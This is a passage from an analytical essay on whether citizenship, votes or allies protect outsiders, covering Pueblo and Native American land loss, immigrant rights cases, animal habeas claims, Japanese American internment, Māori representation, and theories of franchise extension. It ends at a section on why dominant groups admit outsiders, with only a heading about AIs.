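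Both campaigns were well organized, and the Cherokees, like the Pueblos, sent delegations and argued their own case in print. But the clubwomen of 1922 could vote, unlike the women who circulated petitions in 1830. Jackson had also made removal a test of party loyalty, whereas the Bursum Bill's main backer in the cabinet, Interior Secretary Albert Fall, was becoming involved in the Teapot Dome scandal and later went to prison for taking a bribe.

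Delay helped the Pueblos but might not have saved the Cherokees. After 1913 the settlers needed Congress to secure their titles, and until it did they could hardly sell or mortgage the land. Even if the House had rejected the removal bill in 1830, the Cherokees would still have faced Georgia without federal help. The historian Claudio Saunt thinks a few years' delay might have changed the outcome, because an economic crisis and then the conflict over slavery would have intervened. Jenkins and Gray reply that this would have required a series of unlikely events.

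Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. The most plausible answer is the value of what could be taken from the outsiders, since they had determined allies and good legal arguments both times. That also fits the rival view that outsiders are safe only while taking what they have isn't worth the trouble.

The Pueblos' victory was only partial. The Pueblo Lands Act of June 1924 let settlers keep a parcel if they had openly occupied it and paid taxes on it since 1889, or since 1902 under a document that appeared to give them title. These terms were less generous to the Pueblos than Horn's account, which says the act barred outsiders from gaining title to reservation land. The act provided compensation for land that the government could have recovered by suing in time, and it made future sales invalid without the Interior Secretary's approval. At Santo Domingo, the board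 that carried out the act purported to extinguish Pueblo title to about 27,000 acres, according to *25 USC 1777*.

In 1920 the Pueblos led the protest in the press against a bill to make all Native people citizens. *A Simple Act of Justice* (Teeters, 2022) credits Native opposition with defeating the bill. Elizabeth Shepley Sergeant, a journalist who later wrote against the Bursum Bill, also argued against Native citizenship, according to the article *June 2, 1924* in The Nation.

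Many of the people on the other side were citizens and voters. About 5,000 Hispano families had lived on the disputed land for generations, and Horn says thousands of Hispanos lost land because of the fight. Austin admitted that many of them were innocent victims. In Horn's account, the artists supported the Pueblos partly because Pueblo life interested them and their customers more than Hispano life did. A group that relies on allies has to keep appealing to them in a way that voters do not.

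### Rights that belong to any person

In the 1880s San Francisco had about 320 laundries, nearly all in wooden buildings, and Chinese immigrants owned about 240 of them. The city made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of its board of supervisors. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of the roughly 80 others. A man the courts called Yick Wo, who had run his laundry for 22 years, went to jail for not paying a $10 fine.

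In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Yick Wo's release. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Justice Stanley Matthews held that this covers everyone within the country's territory, whatever their race or nationality. Federal law did not allow Chinese immigrants to become citizens, so they could not vote. But the laundrymen's guild paid for good lawyers, and the United States had promised in a treaty to protect Chinese residents.

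The decision protected Yick Wo's business but not the right of Chinese immigrants to remain in the country. In 1889 the Court let the government turn away a returning Chinese labourer who held an official certificate entitling him to return. Four years later it allowed the deportation of Chinese residents who had failed to get a new residence certificate.

*Plyler v. Doe* concerned people whom the government could deport. In 1975 Texas stopped paying for the schooling of children who were not "legally admitted" to the country and let school districts refuse them. *Can Undocumented Children Go to Public School for Free?* (Ansari and John, 2026) describes Rosario and Jose Robles, who had lived in Tyler for five years, owned their home and paid taxes that supported the city's schools. The principal turned their five children away and drove them home. The district wanted $1,000 a year for each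 child.

In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), Texas argued that people who had entered unlawfully were not within its jurisdiction, so the equal protection clause did not cover them. All nine justices rejected that argument. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Texas could not deny undocumented children an education unless doing so furthered some substantial goal of the state. Justice William Brennan stressed that the children had not chosen to break the law. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting, thought it foolish to leave them uneducated but said that legislators, not judges, should decide.

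These children had no vote and no lawful status, but they had committed lawyers from the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which the Ford Foundation had helped to start. *Plyler* and *Yick Wo* refute the claim that citizenship or votes are necessary for protection, but not the claim that outsiders need lawyers. A defender of the membership thesis could say that being a "person" within Texas is itself a legal status, but then almost everyone a state can harm is a member, and the thesis no longer excludes anything.

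*Plyler* has also withstood a hostile majority, which Madison thought a right could not do. In 1994 California's voters approved a measure that would have kept undocumented children out of public schools, but a federal court blocked it. *Plyler* may not be secure, however. *Texas bill would charge undocumented students tuition for public schools* (Ardary, 2026) reports a new proposal in the state where the case began. *Are Undocumented Students' Educational Rights Safe After the Midterms?* (Najarro, 2026) reports that at least four states have passed their own protections while the Trump administration presses for limits.

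The rights of persons are much weaker outside the country. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some Germans in China went on helping the Japanese forces there. An American military commission convicted 21 of them, and the army imprisoned them in Germany. In *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that they could not seek habeas corpus in an American court. They were enemy aliens who had never been in the United States, and the army had captured, tried and held them abroad. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the majority, came very close to the membership thesis. He wrote that American law gives a foreigner "a generous and ascending scale of rights". Lawful presence brings some rights, a declared intention to become a citizen brings more, and naturalization brings the rest.

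The government relied on *Eisentrager* when it held suspected terrorists at Guantánamo Bay, a naval base the United States leases from Cuba and fully controls. In 2006, Congress passed a law to stop the detainees from seeking habeas corpus. The Court struck that law down by five votes to four in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). It ruled that the government could not escape the Constitution by holding prisoners on land it controlled but did not formally own. Justice Anthony Kennedy said that a prisoner's right to habeas corpus depended on his citizenship and status, the fairness of the process that determined that status, the places of capture and detention, and the practical obstacles to a hearing.

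Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian-born citizen of Bosnia, had been held at Guantánamo since January 2002. A judge ordered his release in November 2008, and he went to France the following May. Other detainees also won their cases, but they almost always lost after a series of appeals court rulings, beginning in 2010, made it much easier for the government to justify holding them. The appeals court also refused to extend the *Boumediene* ruling to foreigners whom American forces had captured outside Afghanistan and held at an airbase there.

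Even being on American soil may not be enough to secure constitutional protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that an asylum seeker caught 25 yards inside the border had no constitutional right to a fuller review of his claim.

### What citizenship adds

Even where everyone has basic rights, courts may treat citizens and noncitizens differently. *Citizenship and Punishment* (2014), by the sociologists Michael Light, Michael Massoglia and Ryan King, uses several years of US federal court records to compare citizens and noncitizens with similar offences and criminal histories. Noncitizens were more likely to go to prison, and their sentences were typically a few months longer. In 2008, before adjusting for the type of case, judges imprisoned 96 per cent of convicted noncitizens and 85 per cent of convicted citizens.

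Citizenship predicted sentences better than race or ethnicity did, and accounting for it removed much of the gap between white and Hispanic defendants. Some of the difference between citizens' and noncitizens' sentences may have practical causes. A judge may think a noncitizen more likely to flee, or see little point in probation for someone the government is about to deport. But the difference was largest in districts where the noncitizen population was growing, which suggests that hostility to newcomers also played a part.

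Immigrants who apply for citizenship may be more ambitious or better off to begin with, which makes the effect of citizenship itself hard to measure. In some Swiss towns, residents used to vote on each application by secret ballot. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Dalston Ward (2019) compared immigrants who had narrowly won such a vote with those who had narrowly lost. The winners earned about $5,000 more a year on average over the next fifteen years, and most of the gain went to the more marginalized groups.

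A randomized study in New York found no such gain. From 2016 to 2018 the state held lotteries for vouchers that paid the citizenship application fee of about $700. Entrants were permanent residents with low incomes, between 1.5 and 3 times the federal poverty line. Hainmueller, Cascardi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Access to Citizenship Confer Socio-Economic Returns?*, followed winners and losers through surveys and credit records for up to five years. Winning a voucher raised the share who became citizens by about 36 percentage points but raised income by only 0.2 per cent, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.7 per cent to a rise of 2.2 per cent. The estimated gain for those who became citizens because of the voucher was 1.8 per cent, also indistinguishable from zero.

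Hainmueller and colleagues also found no measurable effect on employment, credit scores, English skills or political engagement. When they ignored the lottery and compared people who had naturalized with people who had not, the new citizens had higher incomes. Many earlier studies may therefore have mistaken existing differences between the two groups for an effect of citizenship.

The Swiss and New York results can both be right. The Swiss study covered a longer period and a different labour market, and a public vote to reject someone may do harm of its own. In New York, everyone in the lottery already had the right to live and work in the country. Citizenship did reduce their fear of deportation. This result is the most relevant to the membership thesis, because deportation is the main loss that a permanent resident still risks and a citizen does not.

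### Beings that can never vote or sue

Animals depend entirely on allies for legal protection. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to treat horses and cattle cruelly, and two years later reformers founded the society that became the RSPCA, which hired inspectors and brought prosecutions. Cruelty laws, now common, give people duties toward animals but normally leave enforcement to officials and give the animal no claim of its own.

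American law protects animals best where protecting them costs people little. The Animal Welfare Act of 1966 does not cover livestock raised for food or the rats and mice bred for research, which make up most laboratory animals. The federal humane slaughter law does not cover chickens, of which Americans kill more than nine billion a year, and many states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws. Allies do sometimes accept a cost. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures, although opponents warned of higher prices.

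The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group of lawyers, wanted courts to recognize that animals have rights of their own. In 2018 it applied for habeas corpus, the writ that had freed Standing Bear, on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. In an experiment some years earlier, she had appeared to recognize herself in a mirror. The lawyers argued that an animal with her mental abilities had a right to liberty and should go to a sanctuary. They did not allege that the zoo was breaking any welfare law.

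New York's highest court rejected a habeas corpus claim for Happy, an elephant, in June 2022 by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that the writ protects the liberty of human beings. She also warned that a ruling for Happy would throw farming, medical research and pet ownership into doubt, and said the legislature should decide on any such change. Judge Rowan Wilson dissented, noting that judges had used the writ for enslaved people, and for women and children who had few legal rights at the time. A judge in Mendoza, Argentina, had granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia in 2016, and she moved to a sanctuary in Brazil the next year. Her case shows that a court can protect a being that will never be able to speak for itself, though moving one chimpanzee did not threaten any industry.

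In *Zoopolis* (2011), the political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that animals need a place in politics. They propose that dogs, cows and other domesticated animals be citizens, because humans brought them into society and bred them to depend on it. These animals would have a right to live in that society, and governments would have to count their interests when deciding what is good for the public. Animals that live among people without being tame, such as pigeons and rats, would be residents with fewer rights and duties than citizens. Humans would treat wild animals much like sovereign peoples and could not take their territory.

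An obvious objection is that a cow cannot help to make laws as citizens do. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that people with severe intellectual disabilities are citizens too, and take part with help from people who know them well. Someone who knows a particular animal could likewise learn what it wants from its behaviour and act as its trustee. Trustees could then represent animals in public decisions that affect them, from town planning to transport.

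This resembles wardship, except that the trustee is supposed to follow the individual's own preferences, which experiments show others can misjudge. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals recommended against fine wire netting for the floors of hens' cages because it thought the netting was uncomfortable. When Barry Hughes and A. J. Black later let hens choose, the hens preferred the fine netting to the heavier mesh that the committee had favoured.

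Such tests have limits. A hen can choose only among the floors she is offered, and an animal may prefer what it is used to or what makes it ill. Larger questions are harder to test. Happy's lawyers said she would be better off in a sanctuary, and the zoo said that moving her could harm her, but no simple test could show whether she would have chosen to move.

Humans would also appoint the trustees, and many of them want cheap eggs. In 1922 the Pueblos could contradict a senator who claimed they supported his bill. A hen cannot object if her trustee misreports what she wants, so her protection depends on other people checking the trustee's claims.

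## When membership failed to protect, or was used to take

Native Americans lost most of their remaining land through the Dawes Act of 1887, which offered them individual farms and citizenship in place of tribal ownership. Their best-organized white allies of the 1880s had campaigned for the law because they believed that a citizen with a deed would be much safer than a member of a tribe with a treaty. The loss of land showed that membership in the dominant polity was not sufficient for protection.

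### How allotment worked

The Dawes Act let the president divide up any reservation he thought suitable for farming or grazing. According to the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, the head of a family received 160 acres, a single adult or an orphan 80, and any other child 40. Federal agents could choose plots for people who had not chosen their own within four years.

The government then held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it and the state could not tax it. After that the owner would get a fee patent, a deed of full ownership. On receiving an allotment, the owner became a citizen and came under state law. If the tribe agreed to sell, the government could buy the remaining land, known as surplus, and open it to settlers. The Treasury held the money, which Congress could spend on the tribe's "education and civilization".

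Congress exempted the Cherokees, Creeks, Choctaws, Chickasaws and Seminoles, among others, and the Senecas of New York. Bunk attributes this to political calculation, since these nations had the most influential voices in national politics. That influence delayed allotment for the first five by about ten years. In 1898 the Curtis Act authorized a federal commission to allot their land whether or not they consented, as Harmon (2003) recounts in *American Indians and Land Monopolies*.

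The Burke Act of 1906 delayed citizenship for new recipients until they got the deed to their land. Its supporters argued that many Native people were unprepared for citizenship and that others had exploited them as voters, according to the encyclopedia article *Burke Act*. The Act also let the Interior Secretary issue a deed early to anyone he judged "competent". An early deed made its recipient a citizen and ended federal protection for the land.

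### Why reformers supported it

The reformers called themselves Friends of the Indian and met every year at Lake Mohonk in New York. Many belonged to the Indian Rights Association, founded in 1882. *B. Indian Citizenship and the Allotment Era* describes its members as respected intellectuals, not extremists. One of them, Merrill Gates, was president of Rutgers and later of Amherst College.

The reformers' reasoning was close to the membership thesis. Settlers and Congress had repeatedly taken land that treaties promised to tribes, but American law protected an individual owner's title, and a citizen could go to court. The reformers also thought Native people should leave tribal life behind. They hoped Native people would survive as small farmers and the tribe would disappear. Theodore Roosevelt later praised the act as "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

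Western politicians wanted the surplus land. According to Teaching American History's *Americanizing the Indian*, when the House considered an earlier allotment bill in 1880, party hardly mattered, but representatives from closer to Native land were more likely to support it. A minority of the House committee on Indian affairs objected that the bill's real purpose was to get the land. "If this were done in the name of Greed, it would be bad enough," they wrote, but they thought it far worse to do it in the name of humanity. *Fatal trade-off*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, quotes the passage as a comment on the Dawes Act, though it dates from 1880.

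Some allies disagreed with the plan. Thomas Bland, who founded a rival organization in 1885, accepted assimilation as a goal but wanted it to be gradual and voluntary. He lost to the reformers whose plan also gave land to settlers. Earlier experiments with individual plots had already provided evidence against the plan, because traders and local politicians had ended up with much of the land, as *History of Public Land Law Development* notes.

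### "Competent" citizens

Franklin Lane, who became Interior Secretary in 1913, sent commissions around the reservations to find people who no longer needed federal protection. One commissioner usually decided a case in 15 to 30 minutes. McDonnell (1981), in *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920*, describes the ceremony Lane devised for handing over land deeds. Each recipient stepped out of a tepee, shot an arrow to mark the end of his Native way of life, and put his hands on a plough. Lane gave him a purse to remind him to save, and pinned on a badge in the national colours. About 200 people received deeds at the first ceremony, on the Yankton reservation in South Dakota in May 1916. Lane had withdrawn 25 other names that morning after learning that many of the new owners had already agreed to sell.

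Many people did not want a deed. Leo Sampson and Allen Patawa, of the Umatilla reservation in Oregon, begged Lane not to issue theirs because they expected to lose the land. Sampson wrote that their neighbours had seen the danger and decided it was better to remain incompetent. Lane refused. His policy was to send deeds by registered mail to people who would not take them, and at Umatilla he also had the tax collector informed.

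In 1917 the Indian Office in many cases stopped examining individuals and began issuing deeds to everyone it classed as having half or less Native ancestry. McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, finds that the office issued more than 32,000 deeds between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. About 10,000 went to people who had not consented.

The land became taxable as soon as the deed was issued. Owners with little cash borrowed against the land to pay the tax and could not repay the loan. Some sold to clear the debt, and others lost the land at a tax sale. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928, "We didn't have the money so had to sell our land." In 1908 the Indian Office found that 60 per cent of the people who had received deeds had already lost their land.

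Three Coeur d'Alene landowners in Idaho, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, refused to accept the deeds or pay the taxes. They argued that the government had promised to hold their land in trust for 25 years. The local agent replied that if all the Indians in the United States met in council for a year, it would not change the law. Wildshoe hired lawyers, and in December 1920 the Interior Department's solicitor concluded that the landowners were right. In *United States v. Benewah County* (1923), a federal appeals court held that freedom from tax during the trust period was a property right, which the government could not take away without the owner's consent.

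This was real protection, but it came from the trust, the part of wardship that citizenship was supposed to replace. It also reached few people. By then the Commissioner of Indian Affairs was Charles Burke, who had sponsored the 1906 act as a congressman. He held that anyone who had accepted a deed and then sold or mortgaged the land had given up the right to complain. McMillen points out that this described most of the people who had lost their land.

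### The scale of the loss

Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, though another official estimate for 1934 was nearly 52 million. The loss is usually broken down into about 60 million acres of surplus land and about 27 million acres of individual plots that left Native ownership.

Citizenship was therefore not the main way the land was lost. The government took the surplus land from tribes rather than individuals, and would have wanted it whatever the legal status of the people living there. Native holdings were already shrinking quickly before 1887. Citizenship did help persuade well-meaning people in the East to support the policy, and after 1906 it came with the deed that exposed a family's own plot to taxes and creditors.

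### Deaths under allotment

*The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy* (Miller, Shane and Snipp, 2024) estimates how allotment affected children's survival. Census takers in 1910 asked Native households what year they had received their land, and asked married women how many children they had borne and how many were still alive. The paper compares women from the same tribe who had received allotments at different ages, adjusting for their age at the census. A woman who received hers at 18 had lived under the policy for longer than a woman of the same age who received hers at 35, and the share of her children who had died was about 6 percentage points (about 17 per cent) higher.

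They also compared tribes, counting the people in each tribe born in a given year as recorded in the 1900 census and again in the 1910 census. They treated any decline as deaths because few Native people emigrated. Among people aged up to 25 in 1900, these birth-year groups shrank by about a third more in tribes that went through allotment during the decade than in tribes that did not.

The comparison of mothers is the stronger evidence. It may understate the harm, because women who died before 1910 could not answer the census. Miller and colleagues had no good data on deaths before 1900, so they could not fully rule out that mortality was already rising in the tribes the government allotted first. A partial check using the 1900 census found little sign of this.

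The comparison of tribes needs more caution. It counts as dead anyone whom census takers in 1910 recorded as white or listed under a different tribe. The estimated losses were larger among people of mixed ancestry, whom census takers could most easily have reclassified. Miller and colleagues prefer the explanation that these people lost their land sooner because officials gave them full title sooner. They also calculate that allotment cut life expectancy at birth by about 14 years, or 20 per cent. These figures imply a life expectancy of about 70 in the other tribes, which is far too high for the period. Miller and colleagues warn that their method is more reliable for changes than for levels.

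The published version, *The impact of US assimilation and allotment policy on American Indian mortality* (Miller, Shane and Snipp 2025), puts the rise in child mortality at a little more than 15 per cent and describes the figure of nearly a third as a secondary result that needs additional assumptions. Even the lower figure represents serious harm from a policy that supporters defended as a rescue. Both analyses end in 1910, before the Indian Office issued most of the early deeds.

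Some families gained from allotment. *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye, 2019) linked land records to the 1940 census and compared allotted households with others from the same tribe on reservations that the government had not divided. Mothers and children in allotted households had about two more years of schooling, and household heads earned about 4 per cent more. Dippel and Frye think families sought education partly to convince officials that they were competent. Those who obtained full title were less likely to own a home or live on a farm in 1940, which suggests that many had sold their land. The results describe only people who survived and whom the researchers could trace.

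### Termination as full citizenship

Congress ended allotment in 1934, but the argument for it returned within a generation. *Citizens with Reservations* (Klann 2017) describes eleven failed bills between 1944 and 1954 that would have "emancipated" competent Native people from wardship. Klann finds that politicians understood wardship as dependence on the government, while Native people understood it as a debt the government owed them under treaties. To Native people, emancipation meant that the government would stop honoring that debt.

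The same idea became federal policy in 1953 under the name "termination." Congress resolved to give Native people the same privileges and responsibilities as other citizens by ending federal supervision of their tribes. Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah, the policy's leading advocate, compared it to the Emancipation Proclamation.

The Menominees of Wisconsin were an early target for termination because they were relatively prosperous. They owned a large forest and a sawmill, and in 1951 they had won $8.5 million from the government for its mismanagement of the forest. They needed Congress to release part of the money, and Watkins told them they would have to accept termination to get it. Members at a small tribal meeting agreed in 1953. Those at a later meeting voted unanimously against it, but Congress passed the termination law in 1954.

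The termination of the Menominee tribe's federal status took effect in 1961. The reservation became Menominee County, the poorest in the state, and the hospital closed. A company took over the forest, and a Milwaukee bank voted the shares of children and of adults whom officials had judged incompetent. The company needed money for taxes, so it began selling lakeside lots to outsiders. The Menominees were citizens and could vote throughout, but there were only about 3,000 of them, and other Wisconsin voters could ignore the issue.

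A Menominee movement led by Ada Deer and others fought the land sales and lobbied in Washington, with lawyers from the Native American Rights Fund. In December 1973 Congress restored federal recognition almost unanimously. President Nixon had repudiated termination in 1970, so Congress no longer had to defy the administration to do this. The Menominees also asked for very little that other voters wanted to keep. They used legal skill, organization and allies to reverse the policy after twenty years. Their citizenship had not prevented termination, and Congress had imposed it in the name of equal citizenship.

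### Japanese American citizens

The internment of Japanese Americans shows that a government can take away the ordinary rights of citizens, whereas the Menominees arguably lost only a special status. In 1942 the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and held them in camps inland. About two-thirds were citizens by birth. Many lost farms, shops and homes because they had only days to sell them.

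In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, for staying in his home area. Robert Jackson, one of the three dissenters, later placed citizens at the top of his "ascending scale of rights" in *Eisentrager*. On the same day as *Korematsu*, the Court ruled in favour of Mitsuye Endo, holding that the government could not keep detaining a citizen whose loyalty it admitted. Citizenship therefore gave Endo some protection in court, but only after she had spent more than two years in custody.

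The government generally gave German and Italian nationals on the mainland individual hearings before interning them, although the United States was at war with their countries too. It treated these foreigners better than Japanese American citizens. Racial hostility was probably the main reason, but there were also millions of voters of German and Italian descent, while people of Japanese descent made up less than 2 per cent of California's population. Japanese immigrants could not naturalize because of their race, and many of their citizen children were too young to vote.

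In Hawaii, people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population. The islands were closer to the fighting and under martial law, yet the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them. Removing the rest would have crippled the economy and a military base, which both depended on their work. That difference supports the bargaining explanation at least as well as the membership thesis, because the army needed their labour, not their votes.

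Congress apologized in 1988 and paid $20,000 to each survivor. By then five Japanese Americans sat in Congress, two of them senators from Hawaii, which had become a state in 1959. Two others, Norman Mineta and Robert Matsui, had been in the camps as children. Their presence helped win the compensation, which came more than forty years late.

### Māori seats and Māori land

In 1867 New Zealand's parliament created four seats for Māori and gave the vote to all adult Māori men, twelve years before it did the same for European men without property. Europeans had 72 seats. In proportion to population, Māori would have had about 15 seats rather than four.

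Two years earlier, parliament had set up a Native Land Court to turn land that Māori communities held in common into titles that individuals could sell. At first the court usually listed no more than ten owners for a block, and those ten could sell land that had belonged to hundreds. Survey fees and debts pushed many into selling. The method and the result were both very similar to those of allotment. Māori held about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and about 27 per cent in 1910. Their members of parliament protested and sometimes slowed the sales, but settlers' representatives could always outvote them.

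The four Māori seats became more valuable when the main parties were evenly matched. After the 1946 election, the Labour government owed its majority to them. This brought Māori voters attention and better welfare, but did not end the loss of land. As late as 1967, parliament passed a law that forced some jointly owned Māori land into ordinary title, which made it easier to sell.

Policy changed in 1975, as thousands of people marched the length of the North Island to protest against land loss. Matiu Rata, a government minister who held one of the Māori seats, had introduced a bill to create the Waitangi Tribunal. The tribunal hears complaints that the government has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs signed with the British Crown in 1840. At first it could consider only new breaches. In 1985 parliament let it consider breaches dating back to 1840, and large settlements followed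 in the 1990s. In 1995 the Waikato-Tainui people received an apology, along with land and money worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what they had lost.

By then Māori had been in parliament for more than a century. The seats gave Rata a position to act from, but protest, a growing urban Māori population and a change in public opinion made his bill possible. The settlements also dealt with tribes as groups with a treaty, which voting for a member of parliament could not do by itself.

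### Refusing membership

The reformers who supported allotment thought citizenship would remedy the harm of exclusion, but many leaders of the Haudenosaunee, the six nations also known as the Iroquois, considered citizenship itself harmful. They held that they were citizens of their own nations, which had treaties with the United States, and that one nation could not naturalize another's people without asking. Clinton Rickard, a Tuscarora chief who had served in the US Army, called American citizenship "just another way of absorbing us and destroying our customs and our government".

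American law required only the government's consent to citizenship. John Elk failed to become a citizen in 1884 because he lacked that consent, and in 1924 Congress made Native Americans citizens without needing theirs. In 1941 a federal appeals court held that Warren Green, an Onondaga, was a citizen and had to serve in the army even if he and his nation rejected the status.

The anthropologist Audra Simpson, a Mohawk from Kahnawà:ke near Montreal, calls this attitude refusal. In *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), she describes people who decline to vote in Canadian or American elections and who cross the border between the two countries as Mohawks, because their nation is older than the border. In her account, asking a state for recognition means accepting its authority to grant or withhold it, so a group that refuses keeps open the question of who has that authority. The political theorist Kevin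 Bruyneel similarly argues in *The Third Space of Sovereignty* (2007) that Native political movements have often rejected the choice between joining the American polity and standing wholly outside it, and have claimed rights against it from a position of their own.

Maggie Blackhawk, a legal scholar and member of the Fond du Lac Band of Lake Superior Ojibwe, uses this history to criticize American constitutional law. In a 2019 *Harvard Law Review* article, she argued that lawyers draw their ideas about protecting minorities mainly from slavery and segregation, where national power and individual rights were the remedy. For Native people, the national government was often the danger, and it used individual rights to break up their communities. The Dawes Act, for example, gave people property and citizenship while taking away the government they shared. Blackhawk thinks power protected Native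 nations, and by power she means treaties, their own courts and legislatures, and a role in making federal law.

Blackhawk's account explains allotment and termination better than the membership thesis does. It also explains why the Menominees wanted federal recognition restored even though they already had every right of a Wisconsin citizen. But a nation that governs itself can mistreat its own members. Julia Martinez sued Santa Clara Pueblo because it denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders, but not to the children of men who did. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear her claim. The decision protected the Pueblo's power to govern itself, but left Martinez to seek a remedy from the government that had excluded her children.

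Separate status did not reliably protect land, either. The Senecas avoided allotment, and the United States had promised in a 1794 treaty never to claim their land. In the 1960s the army flooded about 10,000 acres of it behind the Kinzua Dam. The courts had allowed the project, ruling that Congress could override the treaty.

Defenders of the membership thesis can reply that tribal sovereignty now survives through the dominant polity's institutions. Congress restored federal recognition of the Menominees, and in 2013 it gave tribal courts back some authority over non-Native people who commit domestic violence on reservations. Tribes won such laws with lawyers, lobbying and the support of members of Congress who wanted Native votes. Even nations that reject American citizenship have used US courts. The Onondaga Nation sued New York in 2005 over land the state had acquired in breach of treaties.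 Federal judges dismissed the case because so much time had passed, and the Onondagas then took their complaint to an international human rights body that cannot enforce its findings against the United States.

Someone who shares Simpson's view would not be persuaded, because a people whose land another country controls will have to use that country's courts whether or not joining it is good for them. Their use of the courts shows only who won. The reply is still strong on the narrower question of what has prevented losses. Refusal preserved a claim that citizenship might have ended, but the Haudenosaunee have had few ways to enforce it without persuading American judges and politicians.

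### When membership did protect

A more recent dispute in New Zealand suggests what was missing in the earlier cases. In 2003 the Court of Appeal held that Māori could ask a court to recognize customary ownership of parts of the foreshore and seabed. The Labour government responded with a law that put this land in public ownership and blocked the claims. Tariana Turia, a Māori minister, resigned over the law and helped found the Māori Party, which won four of the seven Māori seats in 2005 and five in 2008.

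By then New Zealand had adopted proportional representation, under which one party rarely wins a majority. The new National government wanted the Māori Party's support, and in 2011 parliament repealed the law and let groups go to court again, though they had to meet a demanding test. Māori could vote and had enough seats for a government to need their support. The law also recognized tribes and extended families as the owners of a customary right, so the group had something to win back.

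No government needed the votes of the Menominees in 1954 or of California's Japanese Americans in 1942. The Dawes Act gave people who received land under it a right to citizenship, but often without a vote they could use, and it was meant to dissolve their tribes. Group recognition mattered less to Japanese Americans, who wanted the government to treat them as individuals, like other citizens. It matters most to people who hold land or authority in common, because a state can respect all their individual rights and still leave them without that land or authority.

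## Why dominant groups admit outsiders, and whether AIs would need humans

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason but was far too weak to resist them or retaliate, however badly provoked. Hume thought that humans would have a duty to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could have no rights or property against humans, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

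Hume believed that people keep rules of justice because they find them useful, and that such rules are useful only among people of roughly equal strength. Someone who can take what he wants gains nothing by promising not to. Hume imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them. The philosopher Annette Baier stresses in *Hume on Resentment* that these creatures are rational enough to obey orders and to resent their low status, but they neither help make nor benefit from the conventions that create rights.

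Hume said that animals were plainly in this position, and that Europeans' great superiority over "barbarous Indians" had tempted them to imagine that Native Americans were in it too and to throw off all restraints of justice. In 1751 this was still largely untrue, because Native nations could do the colonists serious harm and both Britain and France wanted them as military allies. Hume thought that men together had enough force to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually win over individual men and so break up the alliance against them. So even on his account, a weaker group could get rights without force if it found allies on the stronger side.

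### What the dominant group gets in return

One of the main theories of why rulers share power, according to *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020), is that they want citizens to be willing to fight foreign attackers. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men in February 1918, while it was still at war. Many of its soldiers had been unable to vote before then.

The need for workers can have the same effect, but only if the workers can refuse to work. The economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had almost no rights because their owners could force them to work. In Hawaii in 1942, by contrast, the army's need for Japanese American labour helped prevent mass internment. Most Native Americans had little such leverage once the fur trade declined and the European powers stopped competing for their help in war. Settlers mainly wanted their land and could farm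 it without Native labour.

Political parties may also admit outsiders in the hope of winning their votes. In 1866 Conservatives and some right-wing Liberals in the British parliament defeated a Liberal bill to let more working men vote. The next year the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli got a more generous bill through parliament. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, doubt that he was looking for votes. The Conservatives were strongest in the countryside, but the reform increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties. The Conservatives also lost the election that followed, but Disraeli could have miscalculated, so the loss is weak evidence of what he intended.

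Moral persuasion sometimes works too. Acemoglu and Robinson, economists who generally favour explanations based on self-interest, accept that changing values probably explain why British women got the vote. Suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they never seriously threatened a revolution. Women's suffrage also moved little money from rich to poor, so it cost the rich less than giving poor men the vote had.

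Finally, a dominant group may admit outsiders to end their existence as a separate people. The supporters of allotment offered citizenship for this reason. The dominant group gains land or authority when the separate community dissolves, so admission is not a concession. Outsiders may have good reason to refuse it, as many Haudenosaunee did.

### The vote as a promise that lasts

The most developed explanation is fear of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that, to prevent a revolt, a rich elite sometimes has to promise the poor a better deal in the future, and nobody believes the promise unless the poor get the power to enforce it. The elite therefore gives them the vote, even though they will use it to tax the rich.

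In their model, a rich minority holds power over a poor majority. The poor could revolt and win only in some periods, such as during a slump or after a lost war. A revolt destroys part of the economy and leaves the elite with nothing. The elite can prevent one by giving the poor money, or by giving them the vote, which it cannot later take back. Nobody can tax the rich beyond a certain point, because they would move their wealth out of reach.

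As a simplified example, suppose the economy produces 100 in each period, of which the poor get 30 if the elite gives them nothing. A revolt would give the poor 60 in every period from then on and destroy the other 40. Taxes on the rich can raise the poor's income to at most 70, and the poor would vote for that maximum in a democracy.

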